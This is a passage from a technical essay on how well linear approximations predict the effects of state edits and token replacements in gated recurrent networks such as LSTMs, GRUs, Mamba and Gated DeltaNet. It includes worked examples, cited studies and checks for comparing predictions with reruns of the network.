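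The formula is exact only within the layer. The edited layer's output feeds the layers above, where it can change their step sizes and their maps. In Mamba-2, a normalisation step after the recurrence also rescales the output by its overall size, so even the layer's own output is not linear in the edit. If the model is generating text, the edit may also change the next token, and the edited and unedited runs then no longer share their inputs. The formula therefore cannot replace intervention experiments on whole Mamba models, which the next section covers.

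### One reset in ten tokens

A constant-coefficient approximation can still fail badly inside the layer. For example, one mode with $A = -1$ might process ten tokens, with a step size of 4 on a reset token at step five and 0.02 on the other nine. The step sizes sum to 4.18, so a fraction $e^{-4.18}$, or about 0.0153, of a change made at the start remains after all ten steps.

The average step size is 0.418. If we use it at every step, the total is still 4.18 and the ten-step prediction is exactly right. But most questions about interventions concern some other stretch of text:

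| Change made | Effect measured | True fraction left | Average step size, 0.418 | Ordinary step size, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | After step 10 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.819 |
| Before step 1 | After step 4 | 0.923 | 0.188 | 0.923 |
| Just before the reset | After step 5 | 0.018 | 0.658 | 0.980 |
| Just after the reset | After step 10 | 0.905 | 0.124 | 0.905 |

For a change made just after the reset, the averaged model predicts that 12% remains, but the true figure is over 90%. A model linearised at an ordinary token gets that case right but overestimates what remains by a factor of more than 50 whenever the reset falls inside the stretch. Averaging the step sizes is the same as taking the geometric mean of the decays, so this is the same problem as with the LSTM cell. Tests on only complete ten-token runs would not reveal the averaged model's error.

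The same token can also reset one mode and barely affect another, so whether a gate switched may differ across the sixteen modes of a single channel. A step size of 0.25 leaves 78% of a change in a mode with $A = -1$ but only 2% in one with $A = -16$.

Results on Gu and Dao's selective copying task suggest that better constants would not be enough to fix a layer whose coefficients don't depend on the input. The task requires a model to reproduce certain tokens in order and ignore the filler between them, which varies in length. A layer with fixed coefficients, trained directly on the task, reached 18.3% accuracy, and the selective version of the same layer reached 97.0%. Putting the fixed layer inside Mamba's full block, with its output gates, raised its accuracy only to 56.4%. Training could set the fixed coefficients to any values, so a badly chosen operating point is unlikely to explain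 the fixed layer's low accuracy.

On ordinary text the difference is much smaller. In Gu and Dao's tests with models of about 350 million parameters, perplexity was 10.93 with fixed coefficients and 8.71 with all three signals selective. Much of next-word prediction apparently doesn't need selection in the recurrence, although the rest of the network was nonlinear in both cases.

### Replacing a token

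Replacing a token is harder to predict than editing the state. Write $\alpha_t$ for a mode's decay at the replaced token and $w_t$ for what it writes, with primes for the new token. Just after the replacement, the gap between the two runs is

$$\delta_t = (\alpha'_t - \alpha_t)\,h_{t-1} + (w'_t - w_t).$$

The first term comes from the change in the coefficients and depends on what the mode already stored. The second term is the change in the drive.

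Suppose the mode holds 5, neither token writes anything, and we replace an ordinary token with the reset token from the example. The mode falls to 0.09 instead of 4.90, a change of −4.81. If the mode had held 0, the replacement would have had no effect. Because the effect depends on what the mode holds, no fixed weight per word can describe the reset token, just as none could describe "not" in the sentiment networks.

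A Jacobian taken at the ordinary token predicts a change of only −0.77, about 16% of the actual change. It underestimates the change for the same reason as when an intervention shifts an LSTM's gate. In a selective layer, however, the coefficients don't depend on the state, so we can compute the new token's step size and maps directly and put them into the recurrence. If we also recompute the next few steps, which the convolution affects, the result is exact in the first layer. In deeper layers, a replaced token generally changes the input at every later position, so we would have to recompute all of those coefficients, which amounts to running the network again.

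We can see the effect on the whole passage by unrolling the recurrence, as Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, do for a simplified one-layer Mamba whose decay is one minus a sigmoid:

$$
y_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \Big[\prod_{j=s+1}^{t} (1 - g_j)\Big]\; g_s\,(B_s^{\top} C_t)\; x_s .
$$

Each token $s$ contributes its content $x_s$, scaled by how strongly it was written, how well its write map matches the current read map, and how much of it remains after the tokens in between. Replacing the token at position $j$ changes that token's term and multiplies the terms of all earlier tokens by a common factor.

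Shandirasegaran and colleagues also prove results about where such a model learns to put its resets when trained by gradient descent on artificial sequences that mix tokens relevant to the label with irrelevant ones. When the relevant tokens outnumber the misleading ones, the gate learns to open for the relevant features. In a second kind of data, where the label depends on how close together two matching tokens are, the gate mainly learns to close for the irrelevant features. In both cases the step size ends up larger at informative tokens, much like the update gates in the GRU that Fan and colleagues trained to compare two distant tokens. If large Mamba models learn the same thing, linear predictions will tend to fail at the words an analyst is most likely to want to change.

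### The selection signal and the driving input

A token in Mamba has two jobs. It selects the coefficients, and it supplies the number that the layer writes. Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, separate these in a continuous-time version of the model,

$$
\frac{dh}{dt} = A(\Delta(t), x(t))\,h(t) + B(\Delta(t), x(t))\,u(t),
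$$

where $x$ is the selection signal and $u$ is the driving input. In a real Mamba layer both come from the same token.

With the selection signal fixed, the state is linear in its starting value and the driving input $u$, so doubling a change to $u$ doubles its effect on the state. The effect of changing the selection signal need not scale this way, even when $u$ stays the same. An analyst who can edit the layer's internal values could test the two separately, for instance by combining the new token's $u$ with the old token's step size and maps.

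Zubić and Scaramuzza compare selective models to switched systems in which the data are the switching signal. In the previous section's terms, this is a switching linear model whose regimes we can read directly from the text instead of inferring them. The state does not influence the switch, which is the correct assumption for a single Mamba layer, although it was a defect in the basic switching model as a description of an LSTM.

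Switching between stable systems can produce growth, which is a well-known problem. The matrix with rows (0.5, 3) and (0, 0.4) from the first section eventually shrinks every change, and so does its transpose, but alternating the two can make a change grow by a factor of about 9.4 every two steps. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 avoid this because all their transition matrices are diagonal, with entries between 0 and 1. For more general selective models, Zubić and Scaramuzza look for conditions that rule out such growth.

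Their simplest result covers zero driving input. If an energy function lies between two fixed multiples of $\lVert h \rVert^2$, and the system loses energy at a rate of at least $\beta \lVert h \rVert^2$ under every possible selection schedule, apart from whatever energy the input supplies, then the state decays exponentially under any selection signal. A second result allows driving inputs. If a single quadratic energy function falls at some minimum rate for every selection value that can occur, and the write map is bounded, then the state stays within a limit set by the largest input, plus a term from the starting state that decays exponentially.

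These are strong assumptions, and Zubić and Scaramuzza don't claim that every trained Mamba meets them. Mamba's decay factors are all below 1, but a minimum rate of forgetting per token would also require a lower bound on the step size. For example, a token with a step size of 0.001 preserves 99.9% of a mode with $A = -1$.

When a state is edited and the tokens stay the same, the gap between the edited and unedited runs follows the equation with no driving input, so the first result applies directly. That result gives only an upper limit on how much of the edit survives. In the ten-token example, if we know only that every step size is at least 0.02, the limit is 82%, but the true figure is 1.5%. When the tokens differ between the runs, the change in the coefficients acts as an additional driving input, and its size depends on the stored state.

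They also turned a discrete version of their condition into a training penalty and applied it to the Mamba part of a forecasting network, on seven datasets with four forecast lengths each. The penalty reduced violations of the condition by about 92% with almost no change in accuracy. When they corrupted the test inputs, the Mamba state stayed slightly smaller with the penalty than without it, but the forecasts were no better. They suggest that the rest of the network may have absorbed most of the effect. How well the recurrence satisfies the condition seems to be a poor guide to how the whole network responds to a disturbance.

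### Which signal changes the regime?

So far, the step size looks like Mamba's main switch. Gu and Dao take this view and have some evidence for it. When they made only one signal depend on the input, the step size gave the lowest perplexity, 9.81, against 9.98 for the read map and 10.15 for the write map. But these differences are small compared with the drop to 8.71 when all three depended on the input.

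Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, examined which modes carry a channel's output in trained models and whether those modes depend on the text. The study covered five Mamba-1 models from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba and two Mamba-2 models. The texts were 1,024-token windows of English prose, code and technical writing.

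The modes in a channel don't interact, so the output is exactly a sum of one contribution per mode. Mode $i$ contributes $m_{t,i} = q_t\, C_{t,i}\, h_{t,i}$, where $q_t$ is the output gate. If we drop some of the modes from the sum, the squared error over a window is

$$
\sum_{i,j\ \text{dropped}} G_{ij}, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_t m_{t,i}\, m_{t,j} .
$$

The terms with $i \ne j$ matter because two dropped modes can partly cancel each other. One pass over a window gives $G$, which we can use to calculate the error from dropping any set of modes. Bhattacharya checked these calculations against running models in 4,464 configurations, and the two typically agreed to about one part in a million. In Mamba-2, the decomposition holds only before the normalisation step.

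The main comparison is between two ways of choosing which half of the modes to keep. The fixed set contains the modes with the most energy (the largest $G_{ii}$) on separate calibration text. The same-window set contains the modes with the most energy in the window being scored. The gap ratio is the error of the same-window set divided by that of the fixed set, so a ratio of 1 means the fixed set is just as good. At the most affected layer of each model, the ratio was between 0.44 and 0.57, so the fixed set had about twice the error.

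The effect varies a lot with depth. In the smaller Mamba-1 models, it was concentrated in a band of layers somewhat past the middle, and the last layers hardly changed which modes they used. A reduced linear model with a fixed set of modes could therefore work well in some layers and poorly in others.

To find what makes the set of modes change, Bhattacharya reran the decomposition, each time freezing one signal at its average over the texts. If that signal is the cause, freezing it should move the ratio towards 1.

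| Frozen signal | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Write map $B_t$ | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Read map $C_t$ | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Step size $\Delta_t$ | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The Mamba-1 figures are medians over the affected band, and the Mamba-2 figures are medians over all layers. Freezing the write map removed most of the effect, while freezing the step size barely changed it. When only the write map could vary, the Mamba-1 ratio was 0.87, so the write map reproduces a good part of the effect by itself. Freezing also changes a layer's total energy, but correcting for this moved the frozen-write ratio only from 0.964 to 0.968.

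This is good evidence against treating the step size as the main switch. If a regime depends partly on which modes are in use, the write map does most of the switching, and an analyst who watched only the step sizes would miss it. This is because, in each channel's recurrence, the step size multiplies every mode's write by the same number, while the write map can favour one mode over another. The step size does affect the modes' decays differently, but slow modes always keep more of their state than fast ones.

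The slow modes also moved in and out of the top half most often. This makes sense because a slow mode holds the accumulated writes from a long stretch of text, which depend on the text's content.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. Bhattacharya also compared the chosen sets directly, measuring the share of their combined modes that appeared in only one set. In the smallest model, the median was 0.29 for windows from different kinds of text and 0.22 for the two halves of a single window. In all 368 layers of the eight models, the sets differed more between windows from different kinds of text than between windows from the same kind. But in the pilot the first figure was only 1.28 times the second, short of the preset target of 1.5.

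The same-window set also has an unfair advantage because it depends on the text it is scored on. With half the modes dropped throughout the 130M model, perplexity was 14.16 for the fixed set and 11.84 for the same-window set, better than the full model's 12.38. When Bhattacharya chose the modes on the first half of each window and scored the second half, the selection no longer beat the full model and recovered only about a quarter of the same-window set's gain over the fixed set. The important modes change within a few hundred tokens, so even a recent measurement of them is soon outdated.

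The study measures state usage and the error from dropping modes. It doesn't measure how an intervention spreads, and its measurements may not predict that. The gap ratio depends on how the modes in a channel rank against each other, and a reset that wipes all of them at once can leave that ranking nearly unchanged while erasing an earlier edit. The formula for an edit to the state contains the step sizes and $A$, but not the write map. The step size therefore still determines how long the edit lasts, and the read map and output gate determine when it affects the output. The write map matters much more for a replaced token, because it determines which modes the change enters.

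### Rotation in Mamba-3

In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, a change to a mode can shrink but never changes sign. Lahoti and colleagues remove this restriction in Mamba-3 by grouping the state into pairs and turning each pair by an angle that depends on the input:

$$
h_t = \rho_t\, R(\theta_t)\, h_{t-1} + \text{writes}, \qquad R(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}.
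$$

The decay $\rho_t$ is between 0 and 1. With the layer's inputs held fixed, an edit $d$ to one pair is still exactly linear. Rotations in a plane can be done in any order, so after $k$ steps the edit has become

$$
\delta_k = \Big(\prod_t \rho_t\Big)\, R\Big(\sum_t \theta_t\Big)\, d .
$$

We now need to compute the total decay and the total angle from the text. An error in the decay makes the predicted effect too large or too small, and an error in the angle can reverse its sign.

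Lahoti and colleagues illustrate the rotation with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A layer can solve it by rotating the state half a circle at every 1 and leaving it unchanged at every 0. An edit to the state then keeps its sign if an even number of 1s follow it and is reversed if an odd number do. If half the bits are 1s, the average rotation is a quarter circle per bit. After two 1s in a row, the true rotation is a full circle, which restores the edit, but the averaged model rotates it only half a circle and predicts the opposite sign. Small errors in the angle also add up. An error of 0.01 radians per token has little effect over ten tokens but reverses the predicted sign after about 314.

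*Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) tested whether the rotation angle has to depend on the input. The test used parity, with scores scaled so that guessing earns about 0. Mamba-3 scored 100% with input-dependent rotations, 4% with fixed rotations and 3% with none, so a fixed angle was essentially no better than no rotation on this task.

They also set all the angles to zero in trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters and left the decays alone, as a linear approximation would if it tracked only how fast the state decays. In the standard version of the model, perplexity on books rose from 21 to 68 with 2,000 tokens of context, and from 21 to 851 with 64,000. Removing the rotation also left the stored state more closely aligned with each new write, so each write added more to the state's size.

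This shows how much the trained model relies on its rotations, but not that language modelling needs them. When Liang and Song trained 444-million-parameter models from scratch, perplexity on ordinary web text was 12.60 with rotation and 12.68 without. The models without rotation also stayed stable on texts longer than those they were trained on, though they did somewhat worse on these longer texts.

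Two details of Mamba-3 affect how to set up an intervention. First, each update includes both the current token's write and a share of the previous token's, so a replaced token enters the state twice. Second, the efficient implementation rotates the write and read maps by the accumulated angle instead of rotating the stored state, which gives the same outputs. An edit to the stored state therefore keeps its direction as it decays, and the rotation appears only when the layer reads it. Adding the same vector $d$ to the stored state and to the state in the equation above will generally have different effects.

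### Other gated linear recurrences

Most of the recent alternatives are also linear in the state once the inputs are fixed, but they differ in how much an analyst has to record. *TIDES* (Soydan, Bessa and colleagues, 2026) keeps the step size equal to the real time between observations and makes each mode's decay rate depend on the input. One total per channel is then not enough, because a token can speed up the decay of one mode and slow that of another. The order in which modes decay can therefore change from text to text, which is impossible in Mamba-1.

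In one of their tests, a row of simulated detectors lights up and fades at three rates, depending on the zone. A model with constant coefficients could not reproduce all three. They also varied which parts depended on the input in networks of about 30,000 parameters, using recordings of worm movements. Models with fixed write and read maps stayed near chance, even when their decay rates depended on the input. This fits Bhattacharya's finding that much of the benefit comes from the write map. Making the rotation depend on the input slightly reduced accuracy, unlike in Mamba-3, but these models are very small and the classification task has little in common with parity.

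Gated DeltaNet differs in a more important way. Lahoti and colleagues treat it as one of Mamba-3's main competitors, and several large language models now include it. Its state is a matrix $S$, and each token supplies a key $k_t$ (a vector of length 1), a value $v_t$, a decay $\alpha_t$ and a write strength $\beta_t$:

$$
S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t\, k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t\, v_t k_t^{\top}.
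$$

Before the token writes its value, it erases some of what the state holds in the direction of its key. With the inputs fixed, an edit again propagates exactly linearly, but how much of it survives depends on its direction. If $\alpha = \beta = 1$, a token completely removes an edit along its key and leaves a perpendicular edit unchanged. Kimi Delta Attention, a newer related method, also gives each coordinate its own decay.

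The order of the tokens also matters. For example, suppose an edit changes one row of the state by (1, 0), and two tokens with keys (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) follow, again with $\alpha = \beta = 1$. If the token with key (1, 0) comes first, it erases the edit. If it comes second, the other token has already turned the edit into (0.5, −0.5), and (0, −0.5) remains, which is half the edit's original size. Both orders have the same tokens and the same average coefficients, so for Gated DeltaNet, no running total can replace the full product of matrices in the order of the text.

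## Comparing predicted and actual effects of interventions

When you edit the state of one Mamba layer, a formula gives the exact effect within that layer. For a whole network, the only way to check a linear prediction is to make the change, rerun the network and compare the results. This test is simple to run, but it's easy to set up in a way that makes a bad linear model look good.

### What a fair test needs

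The test starts from an undisturbed run, with every state and gate value recorded. We then add a change $d$ of known size at step 0 and rerun the network on the same later inputs. If $h_k$ and $\tilde h_k$ are the states of the two runs after $k$ steps, the true effect is $\delta_k = \tilde h_k - h_k$. The single linearisation predicts $J^k d$ and the step-by-step linearisation predicts $J_k \cdots J_1 d$. For either prediction $\hat\delta_k$, the relative error is

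$$e_k = \frac{\lVert \hat\delta_k - \delta_k \rVert}{\lVert \delta_k \rVert}.$$

A prediction of no effect gives $e_k = 1$, so a useful prediction has to score well below 1. By contrast, the error measure that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used for sentiment networks can be low even for a prediction of no effect. But $e_k$ becomes erratic once the true effect has almost vanished, so the length of $\delta_k$ should appear next to it.

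The analyst should fix the operating point for $J$ before seeing any results, because with twelve candidate fixed points, one will probably fit by luck. If the network generates text, the edited run may produce a different word and then receive it as input, so both runs need the same forced inputs unless that feedback is part of the question. Double precision helps keep very small changes from being lost in rounding error.

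### Four checks

The first check is to vary the size of the intervention, for instance by multiplying $d$ by 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. For small enough changes, the relative error of the step-by-step prediction should shrink in proportion to the size. If it doesn't, the likely causes are a bug in the Jacobian or rounding. If only the single linearisation's relative error levels off as the changes get smaller, the undisturbed run crosses regimes, as in the cell with a reset token.

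The next check is to reverse the sign of $d$. A linear system responds to $d$ and $-d$ with equal and opposite effects, so any nonzero value of $\delta_k(d) + \delta_k(-d)$ is due to nonlinearity. A saturated gate usually fails this check, as the self-clearing cell did. The check can't detect errors that cancel in the sum, but the size sweep can. For example, when a tanh unit rests at 0, the linear prediction is wrong by equal and opposite amounts for pushes of 3 and −3.

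Extending the horizon shows when the prediction fails. A slightly wrong eigenvalue produces an error that grows smoothly with $k$, while a gate that switches makes the error jump. If the jump comes at the same step for every size of $d$, the input probably causes it. If the jump comes earlier for larger $d$, the intervention is probably driving the gate.

Finally, we count the gates that are above 0.5 in one run and below 0.5 in the other at the same step. This is different from counting how often a gate switches within one run, because a reset token that closes a gate in both runs adds nothing to the count. For an LSTM cell, an exact identity gives the effect of each gate's movement (tildes mark the disturbed run):

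$$
\tilde c_t - c_t = f_t \odot (\tilde c_{t-1} - c_{t-1}) + (\tilde f_t - f_t)\odot \tilde c_{t-1} + (\tilde i_t \odot \tilde g_t - i_t \odot g_t).
$$

The middle term is the contribution of the forget gate. It is zero when the cell is empty, even if the gate goes from fully open to fully closed, but it can be large when the gate falls only from 0.99 to 0.6 if the cell stores a large value. The middle term is therefore a better measurement than the count, which is useful as a quick screen.

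| Single linearisation | Step-by-step linearisation | Gates on opposite sides of 0.5 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Few | Both runs stay in one regime |
| Wrong at every size | Accurate for small changes | Few | The undisturbed run changes regime |
| Wrong for large changes | Wrong for large changes | Many | The intervention changes the regime |
| Wrong for large changes | Wrong for large changes | None | Another nonlinearity, or gates that move without crossing 0.5 |
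| Any result | Wrong at every size | Any number | A bug or rounding error |

Real networks will often show a mixture. Rerunning the edited network with every gate fixed at its value from the undisturbed run can confirm whether gates are responsible. If the linear prediction is accurate for that rerun but not for the edited run in which the gates are free to change, the gates' response caused the error.

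### What step-by-step linearisation gets right

For an infinitely small change, the step-by-step prediction is exact by the chain rule:

$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(h_0 + \varepsilon d) - h_k(h_0)}{\varepsilon} = J_k \cdots J_1\, d .$$

This holds even if every gate opens and closes many times in the undisturbed run, because each $J_t$ contains the gate values and slopes of its own step. Automatic differentiation can multiply each Jacobian by the current gap without building the matrix, which takes about as much compute as running the network again. *Reconstruction, forecasting, and stability of chaotic dynamics from partial data* (2023) derives the LSTM's Jacobian and uses it to measure how quickly a small disturbance grows or fades along the trajectory.

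For a finite change, each step adds an error of its own, which the later Jacobians then carry forward. To second order,

$$
\delta_k \approx J_k\cdots J_1 d + \tfrac12 \sum_{t=1}^{k} J_k \cdots J_{t+1}\, D^2F_t[\delta_{t-1}, \delta_{t-1}],
$$

where $D^2F_t$ contains the second derivatives of the update at step $t$ and $\delta_0 = d$. If the gap fades, most of the error comes from the first few steps. If the gap grows, later steps contribute more and more, until the approximation breaks down altogether.

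The linear approximation can also fail when it predicts that an intervention's effect will fade. One example is a GRU unit whose update gate stays at 0.5 and whose candidate is $\tanh(3h)$, so that $h' = 0.5h + 0.5\tanh(3h)$. It has stable states at about −0.995 and 0.995, with a boundary between them at 0. We let it rest at −0.995 and add 1.2, which moves it to 0.205. The Jacobian at the resting state is 0.515, so the linear approximation predicts that the change will shrink to 0.002 after ten steps. Instead, the unit moves to the other stable state, and the change grows to 1.99. The gate stays constant, so the gate count is zero and the failure comes entirely from the tanh. The fourth row of the table shows this case.

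### Repeating the linearisation until it is right

Once the disturbed run takes different gate values, Jacobians from the undisturbed run are the wrong ones. The obvious remedy is to linearise again around the predicted run, which should at least be closer to the truth, and to keep going. Research on computing recurrent networks faster uses exactly this procedure. Lim, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length*, start from a guess for the entire sequence of states, linearise every step around it, solve the resulting linear system and use the solution as the next guess. If $s^{(i)}$ is the guess after $i$ passes, the next one is

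$$
s_t^{(i+1)} = F_t\big(s_{t-1}^{(i)}\big) + J_t\big(s_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)\,\big(s_{t-1}^{(i+1)} - s_{t-1}^{(i)}\big).
$$

This is Newton's method for solving equations, applied to all the steps at once. It is fast because a graphics processor can solve the linear system for many steps in parallel. Lim and colleagues ran an untrained one-unit GRU over a million steps in 15 milliseconds instead of 8.7 seconds, although with 64 units the gain was only about 25%.

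For an analyst, the useful fact is that the undisturbed run can serve as the first guess, with the edited state as the starting point. The first pass is then the ordinary step-by-step linearisation, except that it computes the first step after the edit exactly. Further passes correct it. For the GRU unit above, they give:

| Steps after the edit | First guess | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | True value |
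|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.995 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.376 |
| 2 | −0.995 | −0.288 | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| 3 | −0.995 | −0.631 | 0.624 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| 4 | −0.995 | −0.807 | −0.002 | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 5 | −0.995 | −0.898 | −0.456 | 1.762 | 0.932 | 0.932 |

The first pass predicts a return to the old state. The second predicts that the unit will be across the border for at least three steps. The third linearises near the border, where the slope is 2, so at step 5 it overshoots to a value the unit could never reach. The fourth pass is correct to three decimal places.

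*Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues, 2024) proves that the exact part of the table grows by at least one step per pass, so a run of $T$ steps needs at most $T$ passes from any starting guess. This holds even if we replace the Jacobians with any finite matrices, including zeros. Convergence after $T$ passes is therefore no evidence that linearisation helped, because running the network normally also takes $T$ steps. The Jacobians are informative only if convergence takes far fewer passes.

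Near the solution, the method usually converges. Lim and colleagues prove that the convergence is quadratic, so each pass roughly squares the remaining error, and an error of 0.01 becomes about 0.0001. They also warn that the method may not converge if the first guess is too far off. The later proof shows that in principle it always converges within $T$ passes, but the intermediate guesses can grow so large that the computer's arithmetic fails.

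In their 2024 study, Gonzalez and colleagues used a GRU with only three hidden units that reads back its own output at each step. With random weights, the method converged quickly. After they trained the GRU to generate a noisy sine wave, the linear recurrence became unstable, and they had to reset parts of the sequence to zero repeatedly. The method took 1,225 milliseconds, while simply running the network took 96. A variant that limits how far each pass can move the guess, and uses only the diagonals of the Jacobians, was stable but still took 221 milliseconds.

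A linearisation test on an untrained network can be badly misleading. Disturbances tend to fade quickly under random initial weights, but training often changes this, because a network can only remember something if disturbances last. Trained GRUs don't always cause problems, though. Lim and colleagues used this method to train one to classify worms from recordings of almost 18,000 steps. When the 2024 study repeated the experiment, most training updates needed few passes, but a small number needed orders of magnitude more.

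### Sensitivity sets the number of passes

What separates the easy networks from the hard ones? Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, trace the difference to the average rate at which small disturbances grow. This rate is the largest Lyapunov exponent,

$$\lambda = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac1T \ln \lVert J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_1 \rVert ,$$

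which comes from the same product of Jacobians as the step-by-step prediction. If $\lambda$ is negative, small disturbances eventually die out. If it is positive, they grow roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$, and a disturbance $d$ reaches some size $\Delta$ after about $\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\ln(\Delta/\lVert d\rVert)$ steps. With $\lambda = 0.05$, making an intervention ten times smaller delays the moment when it can flip a gate by only about 46 steps. This is the shift we should look for when we combine the size sweep with a longer horizon.

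In a family of random recurrent networks with different values of $\lambda$, each run for 1,000 steps, the number of passes rose sharply just where $\lambda$ changed from negative to positive. Nine chaotic systems needed between 697 and 30,000 passes over 30,000 steps. "Observers" of the same systems, which are copies that incoming measurements keep pulling back towards the true state, needed between 2 and 14. The Lorenz observer needed 3 passes, but the Lorenz system without measurements needed 30,000, as many as there were steps, so the linearisation saved nothing.

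The sign of the exponent matters more than its size here. Chua's circuit needed 697 passes with an exponent of 0.02, while the Rössler system needed 29,288 with an exponent of 0.01.

When $\lambda$ is positive, a linear model with a small one-step error can also have a large rollout error, which a one-step check can't reveal. The 2025 paper describes a candidate run that is wrong by $\epsilon$ at its first step and then follows the network's rule exactly. Its one-step errors add up to $\epsilon$, but after 200 steps with $\lambda = 0.05$ its distance from the true run would be about $22{,}000\,\epsilon$, unless the gap stops growing first.

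A system that switches between regimes isn't necessarily hard. Gonzalez and colleagues simulated a particle that random forces push around a landscape with two wells. Its motion was stable inside each well and unstable between them, but it spent enough time in the wells that the average exponent was negative (−0.0145). The number of passes grew more slowly than the length of the run.

Even a negative exponent doesn't predict the effect of a large intervention. The GRU unit above has $\lambda = \ln 0.515 \approx -0.66$ at its resting state, yet a push of 1.2 moves it permanently. The exponent describes infinitely small changes to one particular run, so it can't replace the size sweep. The number of passes needed after a real edit would be more informative, and anyone with code for the method could record it.

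Designers can also build networks in which repeated linearisation works well. *ParaRNN* (2025) adapted the LSTM and GRU and trained them as language models with 7 billion parameters. The 2025 paper by Gonzalez and colleagues attributes the fast convergence in these models to limits on the size of the weights, which make disturbances fade. Step-by-step predictions may well be unusually accurate in such models, though fast convergence alone doesn't show how accurate the first pass is. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) reports that the products of Jacobians diverge when the dynamics are unstable on average, which is a serious problem for modelling chaos.

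### Recomputing only the saturated part

Repeated linearisation recomputes everything, but recomputing only the gates may be enough. The best evidence for this comes from transformers, which have no recurrent gates but have a similar saturation problem. An attention weight sets how much one token draws on another. It comes from a softmax function, which, like a sigmoid, is flat where its output is near 0 or 1.

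Researchers often estimate the effect of replacing an activation in a transformer by multiplying the change in the activation by a gradient, a method called attribution patching. *AtP* (2024) shows that this estimate is especially inaccurate when the attention weight starts or ends in a flat part of the softmax. Computing the new attention weights exactly, and using the linear approximation only for the rest of the network, greatly reduced the number of important components that the estimates missed. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score changes by about $\ln(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001 that is 6.9, which is also how far the input to a sigmoid gate at 0.999 must move to bring the gate to its midpoint.

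The equivalent for an LSTM would be to compute the gates exactly on the first step after an edit and linearise from there. I expect this to help most when the edit flips gates immediately, and much less when a gap grows for fifty steps before flipping any gates.

Other transformer results suggest that recomputing the saturated part won't always be enough. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded, and that curvature at the changed component was almost uncorrelated with the curvature responsible for the error ($r = 0.04$). Adding a second-order term usually helped, but it raised the error from 22% to 47% in one case where the changes were too large for it. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. Second-order estimates also fail for saturated gates.

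### Forecasts compared with real runs

No published study seems to have made edits of several sizes to the state of a trained LSTM or GRU and compared both linear predictions with the reruns. Existing evidence covers parts of that test. For example, the forecasts for sentiment networks described earlier were fairly accurate one step ahead but diverged over longer runs.

Eigenvalues alone don't predict error over longer runs. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026) examined networks that forecast chaotic dynamics. The LSTM's one-step Jacobians had a median largest eigenvalue magnitude below 1, which suggests that errors should fade, but its long-run error also depended on systematic bias in the predictions and on the build-up from repeated updates. A Jacobian describes how an existing error changes, but not the new error that a biased model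 adds at every step.

*Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026) has the best example of a constant approximation that nearly suffices. A simplified analysis that treats the coefficients of a network called SpatialRNN as constant in time predicts that disturbances neither grow nor fade. The study checked this by multiplying the exact Jacobians along 100 sequences of handwritten digits, presented one pixel at a time in scrambled order. The size of the product changed by about 6% over 783 steps in the trained network, compared with about 23% before training. Training thus improved the constant approximation here, whereas it made the approximation worse for the sine-wave GRU.

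This comparison is good evidence about size but not direction, because two matrix products can be equally large and still send the same edit in different directions. It also covers only infinitely small changes, so it can't show whether a large edit would push the network out of the regime.

For a forecast that researchers compared with a real push, the best examples are still the mouse experiments described earlier.

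### Linear edits of a GRU's memory

A linear edit changes the state by adding a vector or replacing a component, and the real network then computes the consequences. A linearised forecast replaces the network's computation with a linear approximation, and it can fail when the edit works, or work when the edit fails.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested edits in GRUs trained to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. After the last token, the hidden state has to contain the entire sequence. They trained five networks of each size, and every network repeated between 95% and 100% of sequences exactly.

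Their first hypothesis was that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace of the hidden state. If so, replacing the component for position 3 in one sequence's state with the same component from another's should make the GRU repeat the first sequence with only its third token replaced. They trained a rotation of the state to find the best subspaces, kept the GRU's weights frozen, and counted an edit as successful only if the entire output was right. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

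| Hidden units | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair | Edit scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

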